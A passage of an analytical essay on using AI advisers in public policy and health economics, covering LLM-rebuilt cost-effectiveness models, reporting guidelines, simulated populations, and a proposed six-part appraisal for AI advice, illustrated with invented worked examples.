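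score = α × reduction in perceived harm − β × cost + γ × public support

Members of the public suggested the measures and rated their support for them. The researchers estimated the costs themselves. To estimate the reduction in harm, a language model rewrites a story about the future as if the measures were in force. A model matched to the public's earlier ratings then rates how much less severe and widespread the harm has become. The 31 possible measures against political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways, so the system keeps improving promising combinations instead of trying them all.

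The system picks a few cheap and popular measures when the three weights are equal, and many varied ones when harm reduction gets priority. Policymakers can therefore see how much the selection depends on their values, although the harm figure is still a model's estimate of what people would think of a story.

### Rebuilding health-economic models

Health economists can run an easier test by asking a language model to rebuild a published cost-effectiveness model, such as the one Vertex made for exa-cel, and comparing the results with those of the original.

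The early attempts needed a lot of help. Reason, Rawlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to Automate Health Economic Modelling*, had GPT-4 program two published cancer models from detailed prompts. Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues (2025), in *ELEVATE-GenAI*, report that 93% of the lung cancer runs had no errors. The kidney cancer model worked only after the researchers simplified its calculations, but its cost per QALY was then within 1% of the published figure. Designing a model was riskier than programming one. *Can Large Language Models Generate Conceptual Health Economic Models?* (2024) describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 sometimes drew up implausible disease pathways, such as a cure for hepatitis C after the patient had developed liver cancer.

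Missing details also led to mistakes. In *Exploring The Feasibility Of Generative Artificial Intelligence In Replicating Health Economic Models*, Samur, Langer and colleagues (2025) used a system based on GPT-4 to rebuild a model of ulcerative colitis. It extracted the costs correctly from the published article but confused the health states. It did much better with a fuller technical report, though it still couldn't work out all the probabilities of moving between states.

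By 2026 the programming had become much easier. In *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.0 an article about the antidepressant venlafaxine and asked it to program the cost-effectiveness model the article described. The code ran the first time, but its results did not match the article's. When the researchers asked what was missing, ChatGPT identified three inputs that the article had not fully reported, including the drug's price and the relapse rate on placebo. It then chose plausible values that made the results match.

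Finding the gaps was impressive, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. An invented example shows why. Suppose an article reports only a cost of £10,000 per QALY. Both of these versions fit:

| | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | Cost per QALY | Cost per QALY if the drug becomes £500 cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | £2,000 | 0.2 | £10,000 | £7,500 |
| Version B | £1,000 | 0.1 | £10,000 | £5,000 |

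The versions give different results once someone enters a new price, which Hawkins and colleagues hope clinicians will do. Reporting costs and QALYs separately would rule out many false matches, but probably not all. The team checked the code and rebuilt the model independently, which guards against programming errors but cannot confirm the missing inputs. Three of the four researchers work for Viatris, which sells venlafaxine.

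*Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools* (2026), presented at a conference in November, compares Claude with GPT-5.5. For a cancer treatment, the two models reproduced these shares of the published QALY gain:

| Type of model | Claude | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival curves | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Three health states | 105.8% | 82.5% |
| Five health states | 98.0% | 103.7% |

The study describes this accuracy as reasonable, which is fair for a first draft, but the errors could change a NICE decision. If a treatment's true cost is £30,000 per QALY and the rebuilt model calculates only 82.5% of the QALYs, the estimated cost per QALY rises to about £36,400, just above NICE's current range.

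AI agents have also begun to help build new health economic models. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence as a Co-Developer of Health Economic Models* (2026), agents did most of the technical work, including finding evidence and checking quality, on a model of ADHD treatments for adults. People still had to judge the model's structure, and they caught invalid references and incorrect inputs. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Automated Health Economic Model Development* found that AI cut building time by about 30% to 40% across four models.

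The person presenting a model also has to understand it. *Identical Outputs, Divergent Defensibility* uses the term "cognitive debt" for the risk that a model runs but its analyst cannot fully explain it. In the paper, an analyst had AI build the same model twice, once from a single broad request and once in parts the analyst specified. The two versions agreed within 1% on cost-effectiveness, so checking the results alone would not show which one the analyst understood better.

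Performance also varies between tasks in the same project. *Updating CMV protocols in lung transplant patients* (Enriquez et al., 2026) found that Microsoft Copilot could accurately analyse the costs of preventing a viral infection after a lung transplant, but that its treatment protocol was not ready to use.

Rebuilding a model also does not change its assumptions. An exact copy of PenTAG's fracture model would still assume that every patient with a false-positive result has a hip operation. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee encountered the same limitation with its AI reviewer.

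### What researchers should report: ELEVATE-GenAI

Fleurence and colleagues wrote ELEVATE-GenAI for ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, as a guide to reporting research in which a language model does substantial work. It covers ten topics and rates how well developed the methods for assessing each one are:

| Topic | What researchers should report | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, access and training data | Well developed |
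| Accuracy | Comparison with experts or a known answer | Partly developed |
| Completeness | Whether the output covers everything the task needs | Well developed |
| Factual checks | Invented or misreported facts, and corrections | Well developed |
| Reproducibility | Prompts, settings and dates, and whether the method works elsewhere | Well developed |
| Robustness | Whether small changes in the prompt alter the output | Well developed |
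| Fairness | Differences between social groups | Poorly developed |
| Deployment | Computing set-up, time and cost | Well developed |
| Uncertainty | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy | Poorly developed |
| Security | Protection of personal and confidential data | Poorly developed |

Fairness and uncertainty, two of the three weakest areas, are also central to an appraisal. Researchers may skip an irrelevant topic if they explain why.

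An optional score gives 3 points for a topic that is clearly reported or does not apply, 2 for an ambiguous one and 1 for a missing one. Fleurence and colleagues applied the guidelines to the 2024 GPT-4 study and found seven topics clear, one ambiguous and two missing, for a score of 25 out of 30. The scale is rather lenient, since a study that reported nothing would get 10. They warn that the score measures how complete the reporting is, not how good the research is.

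The researchers had tried the guidelines on only two studies, and they expect AI agents to need extra guidance. The guidelines also rely heavily on comparisons with known answers. A company seeking approval for a new drug may have no published model to compare with, so readers still have to judge whether its model's assumptions make sense.

### The dispute over simulated populations

In April 2026, Luo, Arora and Guirado argued in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that governments should not base important decisions on simulated people unless the simulations meet strict conditions. One reason is that even an accurate simulation can do harm. A government could use a model of how immigrants respond to policy to design better services, or to deport more people. The other reason is that a simulation can mislead if it is inaccurate, and the inaccuracy is hard to detect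 because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government did not choose.

They propose three conditions:

- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings. Developers should check them against people's own accounts as well as historical data, which may reflect past discrimination, and state what the simulation cannot capture.
- The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes, and should be able to challenge the interpretation before it influences policy.
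- The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios and who tested it. The body that commissioned it should not control the testing, and people affected should have a way to contest its use.

Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish a report on how they built and tested each simulation, and to update the report as governments use the simulation. They worry that a provisional result, once in a policy document, will become the baseline for later work.

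People who build simulations generally make more modest claims for them than these warnings might suggest. Barnett and colleagues write that simulations should "support, never replace, decision-makers", and they present theirs as a way to choose which policies to evaluate properly later. They also meet part of the second condition, since members of the public suggested and rated the measures. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán summarise a 2025 paper by Anthis and colleagues, who argue that simulations are already useful for exploratory and pilot studies but list bias and sycophancy among the unsolved problems.

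Barnett and colleagues cite research in which language models sometimes predicted experimental results better than human forecasters. Builders could test their simulations in the same way, because a randomised experiment provides the comparison that Luo and colleagues say is missing. If a hospital group introduced the £10 charge at half its clinics, chosen at random, it could compare the simulation's forecast with the actual difference between the two halves. This works only for policies that someone can try on part of the population, which excludes many of the largest.

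Le and colleagues' experiments give more reason for caution. They replayed 121 cases in which a simulated actor had accepted another's proposal. The actor took the suggested action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% with the full argument for it, and 40.5% when the prompt merely named the action as an option. In another simulation, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. When the instructions asked for partners from the other side, 37 of 72 coalitions included both.

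Suppose the hospital simulates 10,000 patients to find out how many would put off care because of the charge, and the charge stops being worthwhile if 300 do. The simulated count may well exceed 300 if the prompt mentions that patients can stop booking, and may stay below 300 otherwise. The manager would then be mistaking the effect of the prompt's wording for a forecast of what patients will do.

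The strict conditions seem right for a number like that, which could decide the policy, but excessive when a manager only wants ideas about what might go wrong, because a bad idea takes only a few minutes to check. Luo and colleagues would reply that ideas and rough numbers tend to end up in official documents. The hospital could avoid most of the problem by using the simulation to write questions and then phoning some of the patients who missed appointments last month to ask them.

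## Should AI advice come with an appraisal?

An AI adviser should include an appraisal when it recommends something that would affect many people or that an official could not easily undo, such as a new charge, a regulation or a change to a national service. It should not have to write one for every X-ray it reads. Existing rules for government AI mostly cover the system before launch, so this would be a new duty, and there are reasonable objections to it.

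### What the adviser and the official would supply

A procedure comparable to Circular A-4 or a NICE appraisal would have six parts:

1. The adviser describes the baseline and at least two other options, including one that is cheaper or milder than the one it recommends.
2. It lists the effects it has counted and those it has left out, with a reason for each omission.
3. It shows separate results for groups that the decision would affect differently.
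4. It gives a range for every important estimate, and the source of that range.
5. It identifies the assumption most likely to reverse the advice, and the value at which that would happen.
6. A named official signs the appraisal and answers for the decision.

A person signs the appraisal because a model cannot take responsibility. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) compare a language model to a calculator that returns plausible text instead of an exact answer. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Accountability means that a specific person answers for each decision to which a model contributed. Transparency requires policymakers to disclose more as the model's role grows from correcting grammar to supplying substance. The paper applies this principle to itself, disclosing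 that a model helped gather sources, criticised parts of the text and wrote the first draft of a table.

A health department could follow all five CRAFT principles without setting a baseline, considering alternatives or estimating effects, so it might still not know how many patients its policy would harm.

A signature also means little if the person signing cannot change anything. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on AI in British public services. Those working on special educational needs described a mismatch between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and the people with the authority or skill to act.

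### An invented example: automated follow-up calls

Suppose an AI adviser recommends replacing one million clinic follow-ups a year with automated phone calls. (Every figure in this example is invented.) Each call saves £20, or £20 million in total. The calls miss some complications that a nurse would have noticed. The adviser estimates that this would harm between 100 and 500 patients, who would lose an average of 0.5 QALYs each. At £30,000 per QALY, each of these patients counts as a loss of £15,000:

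net gain = £20 million − (£15,000 × patients harmed)

The net gain is between £12.5 million and £18.5 million a year. It would fall to zero if about 1,333 patients were harmed, which is far above the top of the range, so the calls look like a safe choice.

The results by group are more worrying. Suppose 15% of patients, such as those with hearing loss, dementia or little English, face five times the risk of the others. Their share of the harm is:

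(0.15 × 5) ÷ (0.15 × 5 + 0.85) = 47%

If the calls harm 300 patients, about 141 of them belong to this group. A manager who sees that figure will probably want a third option, in which these 150,000 patients keep their appointments. It saves £17 million instead of £20 million, but avoids nearly half of the harm:

| Patients harmed if everyone gets calls | Net gain if everyone gets calls | Net gain if high-risk patients keep appointments |
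|---|---|---|
| 100 | £18.5 million | £16.2 million |
| 300 | £15.5 million | £14.6 million |
| 500 | £12.5 million | £13.0 million |

The third option becomes the best at about 427 patients harmed, which is within the adviser's own range. With only two options on the list, the advice seemed to hold until 1,333 patients were harmed. An adviser that overlooks a good option will therefore report a switching value that is too reassuring.

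The manager must also make a moral choice. If the calls harm 300 patients, keeping the appointments costs £3 million and saves about 70 QALYs, or roughly £43,000 per QALY. That is more than NICE normally accepts, but the manager may still think it wrong to save money largely at the expense of disabled patients. The appraisal at least shows how much it would cost to avoid doing so.

The £20 needs checking too. If it is mostly nurses' time, the clinics benefit only if the nurses can do something else useful with it. If half of that time is wasted, the gain from the calls disappears at 667 patients harmed, and the third option becomes the best at 213. Lyu and colleagues heard that British councils face this problem, because they usually record savings from AI as hours rather than money they can cut from a budget.

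The adviser would have to list what it left out, such as patients' travel time, which favours the calls, and worried patients' extra GP visits, which count against them. It would also have to confirm that the range of 100 to 500 excludes complications that nurses already miss.

Narrowing that range would be difficult because the calls would harm only about 2 to 10 patients in a pilot of 20,000. The manager could instead plan a review after 200,000 calls and restore appointments for high-risk patients if the calls had harmed more than about 85 people. To count those harmed, the clinics would need a comparison group that still had ordinary follow-ups.

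### Matching the effort to the stakes

Suppose a careful appraisal costs £2,000 in staff time. If calls for everyone would harm 500 patients, choosing them over the third option loses about £500,000, so the appraisal pays for itself if it raises the chance of the right choice by 0.4 percentage points. For the £10 hospital charge, which was worth about £60,000 a year, it would have to raise that chance by more than three percentage points.

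| Decision | What the advice should include |
|---|---|
| Care of one patient, with a tool that repeats the same task | Nothing extra, because the health service appraises the tool once |
| A change at one hospital that managers can reverse | A page with the baseline, an alternative, the main effect left out and the switching value |
| A regulation or a change to a national service | All six parts, with outside review and publication |

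The amount of money at stake should not be the only factor in deciding whether AI advice needs an appraisal. Selbst argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that impact assessments are most useful when a project's effects are hard to measure, the people who could estimate them have little reason to do so, and the public has no other way to find out. He is writing about private firms, but the test also works for officials. A cheap local change whose effects nobody monitors may need more analysis than a large purchase that auditors will examine anyway.

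If 100 hospitals ask the same AI adviser about the same charge, each decision needs only a one-page appraisal, but together the decisions amount to something close to a national policy. The health department could prepare one full appraisal and let each hospital add its own figures.

### What officials would gain

The list of omissions gives a reader a starting point for checking the advice. In the first answer about the £10 charge, nothing prompted the manager to think about patients with dementia. The list will not include an effect the adviser never considered, so an official should compare it with a standard set of problems, such as the seven in Shu's benchmark.

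A common format also lets the manager compare advice. If two models recommend different options for the follow-ups, the manager can see whether their appraisals differ in the number of patients harmed or in how much weight they give each harmed patient. Hospital records could settle a difference over the number of patients, but not one over the weight.

Officials can also check written estimates against what happens later. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) note in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that people often argue for assessing systems after launch because the most important effects may be those nobody could predict. But investigators can trace a mistake only if someone recorded the earlier choices.

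The ranges would be useful even before anyone checks them. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) found that models' wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a wide range is a sign that a forecast needs more evidence. It also found that decision-makers choosing the most promising tenth of the results would change 21% to 40% of their choices if they went by the upper end of each forecast instead of the average.

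AI has also made this kind of document much quicker to write. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), which describes a commercial tool for drafting drug applications, cites a study in which a model summarised clinical notes up to 28 times faster than doctors, with no loss of completeness or accuracy. A model can write the paragraph on harmed patients in seconds, but gathering the evidence for it is still expensive because someone has to run the pilot.

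Many public bodies would have little experience of appraisal to build on. Lyu and colleagues report that councils buy AI without rigorous cost-benefit analysis, often because they fear falling behind. The councils' discussions rarely cover baselines, error rates or the time staff spend correcting the AI's work. The interviews took place in mid-2025 and don't show how many councils this describes. They also concern the purchase of AI systems, not the advice those systems give. Still, a council that didn't ask for a baseline when it bought an AI adviser seems unlikely to ask for one when it receives the system's advice.

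### Figures that look too certain

An appraisal can give bad advice false authority. A manager might doubt a chatbot's claim that the calls are "probably safe", but trust an estimate that they would harm 100 to 500 patients.

The ranges that AI models give with their forecasts have often been too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models to forecast 1,000 quantities and give ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The best model's ranges did so 79.1% of the time. When the true value was above 100,000, most models' ranges contained it less than 65% of the time. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and several models have been released since.

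Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that small models' 99% ranges contained the right answer only about 65% of the time. A fairly simple correction raised this to about 99%. They gave the models questions with known answers, measured how far each correct answer fell outside the model's range, and widened later ranges accordingly.

A health service could do the same with past decisions. With 19 decisions and a target of 90%, it would widen each new range by the second-largest miss. If that miss was 150 patients, the range for the follow-up calls would grow from 100–500 to 0–650. Calls for everyone would still be better than the baseline, but the third option would be harder to dismiss. The method works only if the new decision resembles the old ones. Few hospitals have 19 similar decisions, so a national body would have to collect them.

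*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people trust an AI's suggestions more, even wrong ones, while links to sources helped people reject the wrong ones. An AI adviser should therefore also link its estimate of the number of patients harmed to a study or a set of records. A careful reader will then be persuaded only if the source supports the figure.

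An AI system can keep perfect records and still give wrong advice. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, tested a system that recorded everything an auditor would need and cited only documents it had retrieved. An auditor who checked only those records would have found no fault, but the system reached the correct decision in just 53.8% of 600 tasks. The model was small and the policies were mostly invented, so current advisers may do much better.

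### Filling in boxes

Officials may also complete the six parts as a formality. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues warn in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that organisations which judge their own assessments can end up recording only that an assessment was done. They cite Canadian critics who consider their government's scored questionnaire shallow.

AI could make this worse. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) gave people testing a shopping assistant an AI tool that drafted their reports. The testers often accepted its drafts with few changes. Some of those drafts may not have needed more changes, but a manager signing an AI-written appraisal could easily accept it in the same way.

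People seem to accept less bad AI advice when they have to explain their decisions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four of which contained deliberate flaws such as invented references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion adopted 65% of the flawed ones. Students who also had to justify each decision in writing adopted 41%, and they accepted good suggestions about as often as the others did. However, many of the justifications were superficial, and 41% is still a lot. The study involved only 129 students, who had less at stake than an official would.

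The official could appraise the advice by writing a sentence on why each main estimate is believable. The form should require the same effort whether the official agrees or disagrees with the adviser. SweetREX, by contrast, required more writing to keep a rule than to delete one.

Selbst offers a more modest defence of impact assessment, which he says has two aims: making developers think about harm early, and leaving a record from which governments can learn. Firms' interest in profit and in avoiding lawsuits undermines the first aim, but the second can be met even when firms comply imperfectly. A health department with 200 mediocre appraisals could still learn which kinds of estimate were usually wrong.

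### Who decides what counts as an impact

Every appraisal turns harm into something an organisation can record. Metcalf and colleagues call the result an "impact" and point out that it only stands in for the harm. For example, an environmental assessment measures pollutants in a river, while the harm is illness among people who drink from it. The US care-management software had the same weakness because it used spending to represent illness.

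Their most disturbing example is a consultancy's 2018 assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar. It recorded an impact on the right to security because Facebook might not identify and remove accounts that incited violence. It did not mention the refugee crisis that critics accused Facebook of contributing to, in which 650,000 Rohingya people had fled to Bangladesh.

Watkins and colleagues add that organisations tend to assess whatever is easy to measure. A city can estimate a new development's effect on tax revenue much more easily than its effect on neighbours' sense of community. They consider the choice of which impacts to assess an ethical one, because it gives some people's concerns priority over others'. In the follow-up example, the adviser counts lost QALYs but not the loneliness of a patient who had few visitors to talk to besides the nurse.

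A system can also do harm when it works as its designers intended. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* gives the example of facial recognition, which can lead to a wrongful arrest when it makes a mistake but can also discourage people from joining a protest even when it is accurate. An appraisal that counted only errors would miss this second kind of harm.

These criticisms are right, but they apply at least as strongly to advice without an appraisal. An adviser that writes "the calls are worth introducing" has also decided which effects matter, but hasn't listed them for anyone to dispute. The criticisms are a good reason to describe each harm in ordinary words beside its figure, and to ask patients what is missing before the official signs. Watkins and colleagues warn that such consultation can be done just for show, so the appraisal should record which suggestions the official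 rejected and why.

Metcalf and colleagues also observe that an assessment does not reduce harm by itself. They think it creates accountability only if it goes to a body that can demand changes or provide a remedy. For the follow-up calls, that body could be a hospital board with the power to restore appointments.

### One model's mistakes in every hospital

Suppose 40 hospitals appraise the calls separately, and each has a 20% chance of forgetting deaf patients. About eight will forget, and they may hear about the problem from the other 32. If all 40 use the same model, either all will forget or none will.

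Asking several models adds limited accuracy because they tend to make the same errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging three equally good forecasts cuts the typical error by about 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 8% at a correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a truly surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The study also used older models.

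Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. When models graded other models' answers, they also tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they would have made too.

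A shared mistake is easier to correct, however. Once someone notices the missing deaf patients, the supplier can change the instructions for all 40 hospitals, whereas someone would have to tell 40 separate analysts one by one. The hospitals would have to publish their appraisals in a common format, so that an outsider could see the same gap in all of them. Each year, they should also ask a few people to appraise the calls without using AI. Fourie and colleagues also recommend keeping the ability to work without AI, because policymakers who depend on a model lose control over their own work.

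### Delay and length

A week's delay to the follow-up calls would lose between £240,000 and £360,000 of net gain. Some of the appraisal can be done while engineers set up the phone system. The hospitals could also start with the 850,000 lower-risk patients, which is the best or nearly the best option throughout the range, and decide about the rest later. In an emergency, an official could act on a one-page version and complete the appraisal afterwards, as long as someone sets a date for it.

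Length may be the harder problem, because an AI adviser can produce 80 pages as easily as eight. The official should receive a single page with the options, the omissions, the results by group and the switching value, with the calculations in an annex. A reviewer can check a random sample of the figures rather than all of them. If one figure in ten is wrong, tracing 20 back to their sources gives nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one error, and the reviewer can then send the whole document back.

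### Three ways to divide the work

In the simplest design, the AI adviser fills in the form and the official signs it, which can produce good results. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), experts judged plans for handling research data, written by people and by AI models, without knowing who had written each one. They were most satisfied with a GPT model's plans and found the fewest errors in them. A Llama model's plans came last, so the results depend heavily on which model the official uses.

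A completed form can also contain figures that the model had no way of knowing. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested AI-written reports on disasters. For Cyclone Idai, the drafts covered the required topics about as fully as professional reports did. But the models worked from social media posts that lacked most of the official figures, so even a better model could not have recovered the missing ones. Similarly, an AI adviser without access to hospital records could not know how many patients were harmed.

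In the second design, the official writes the appraisal and the AI looks for missing options, groups and effects, so the official has thought about the decision before seeing a polished answer. In the closest experiment, reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked on difficult diagnostic cases with an AI that compared its own opinion with theirs. They were right 85% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, so the trial does not show that it is better for people to go first.

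The AI alone scored 90%, which was not clearly different from either group's score. When a task has a known answer, one might reasonably ask what the clinician added. The choice between the follow-up options has no known answer, because the manager has to decide how much protecting high-risk patients is worth.

Criticism from an AI may also produce more text without improving it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who received objective feedback on their writing added about 15 words on average, while those who received mildly flattering feedback added about 7. The final texts did not differ detectably in quality. An official should therefore have to answer only the AI's two or three most important objections.

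In the third design, the official and the AI adviser each prepare an appraisal, and a separate body reviews both. If only one appraisal mentions deaf patients, the reviewer will notice. Only this design includes someone with the power to demand changes, which Metcalf and colleagues consider essential. It is also the most expensive of the three. If each review takes three days, a body that handles 200 a year needs about three full-time reviewers, which is affordable for national decisions but not for every hospital charge.

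The second design is probably the best default. It costs little more than the first, and the official has to think about the options before the AI suggests any. The first is good enough for small, reversible changes, while regulations and national services justify the third. The reviewers should not depend on the companies whose systems they review. Selbst expects private assessors who depend on those companies to want a reputation for being friendly to their clients, so the health service or the government should pay the reviewers.
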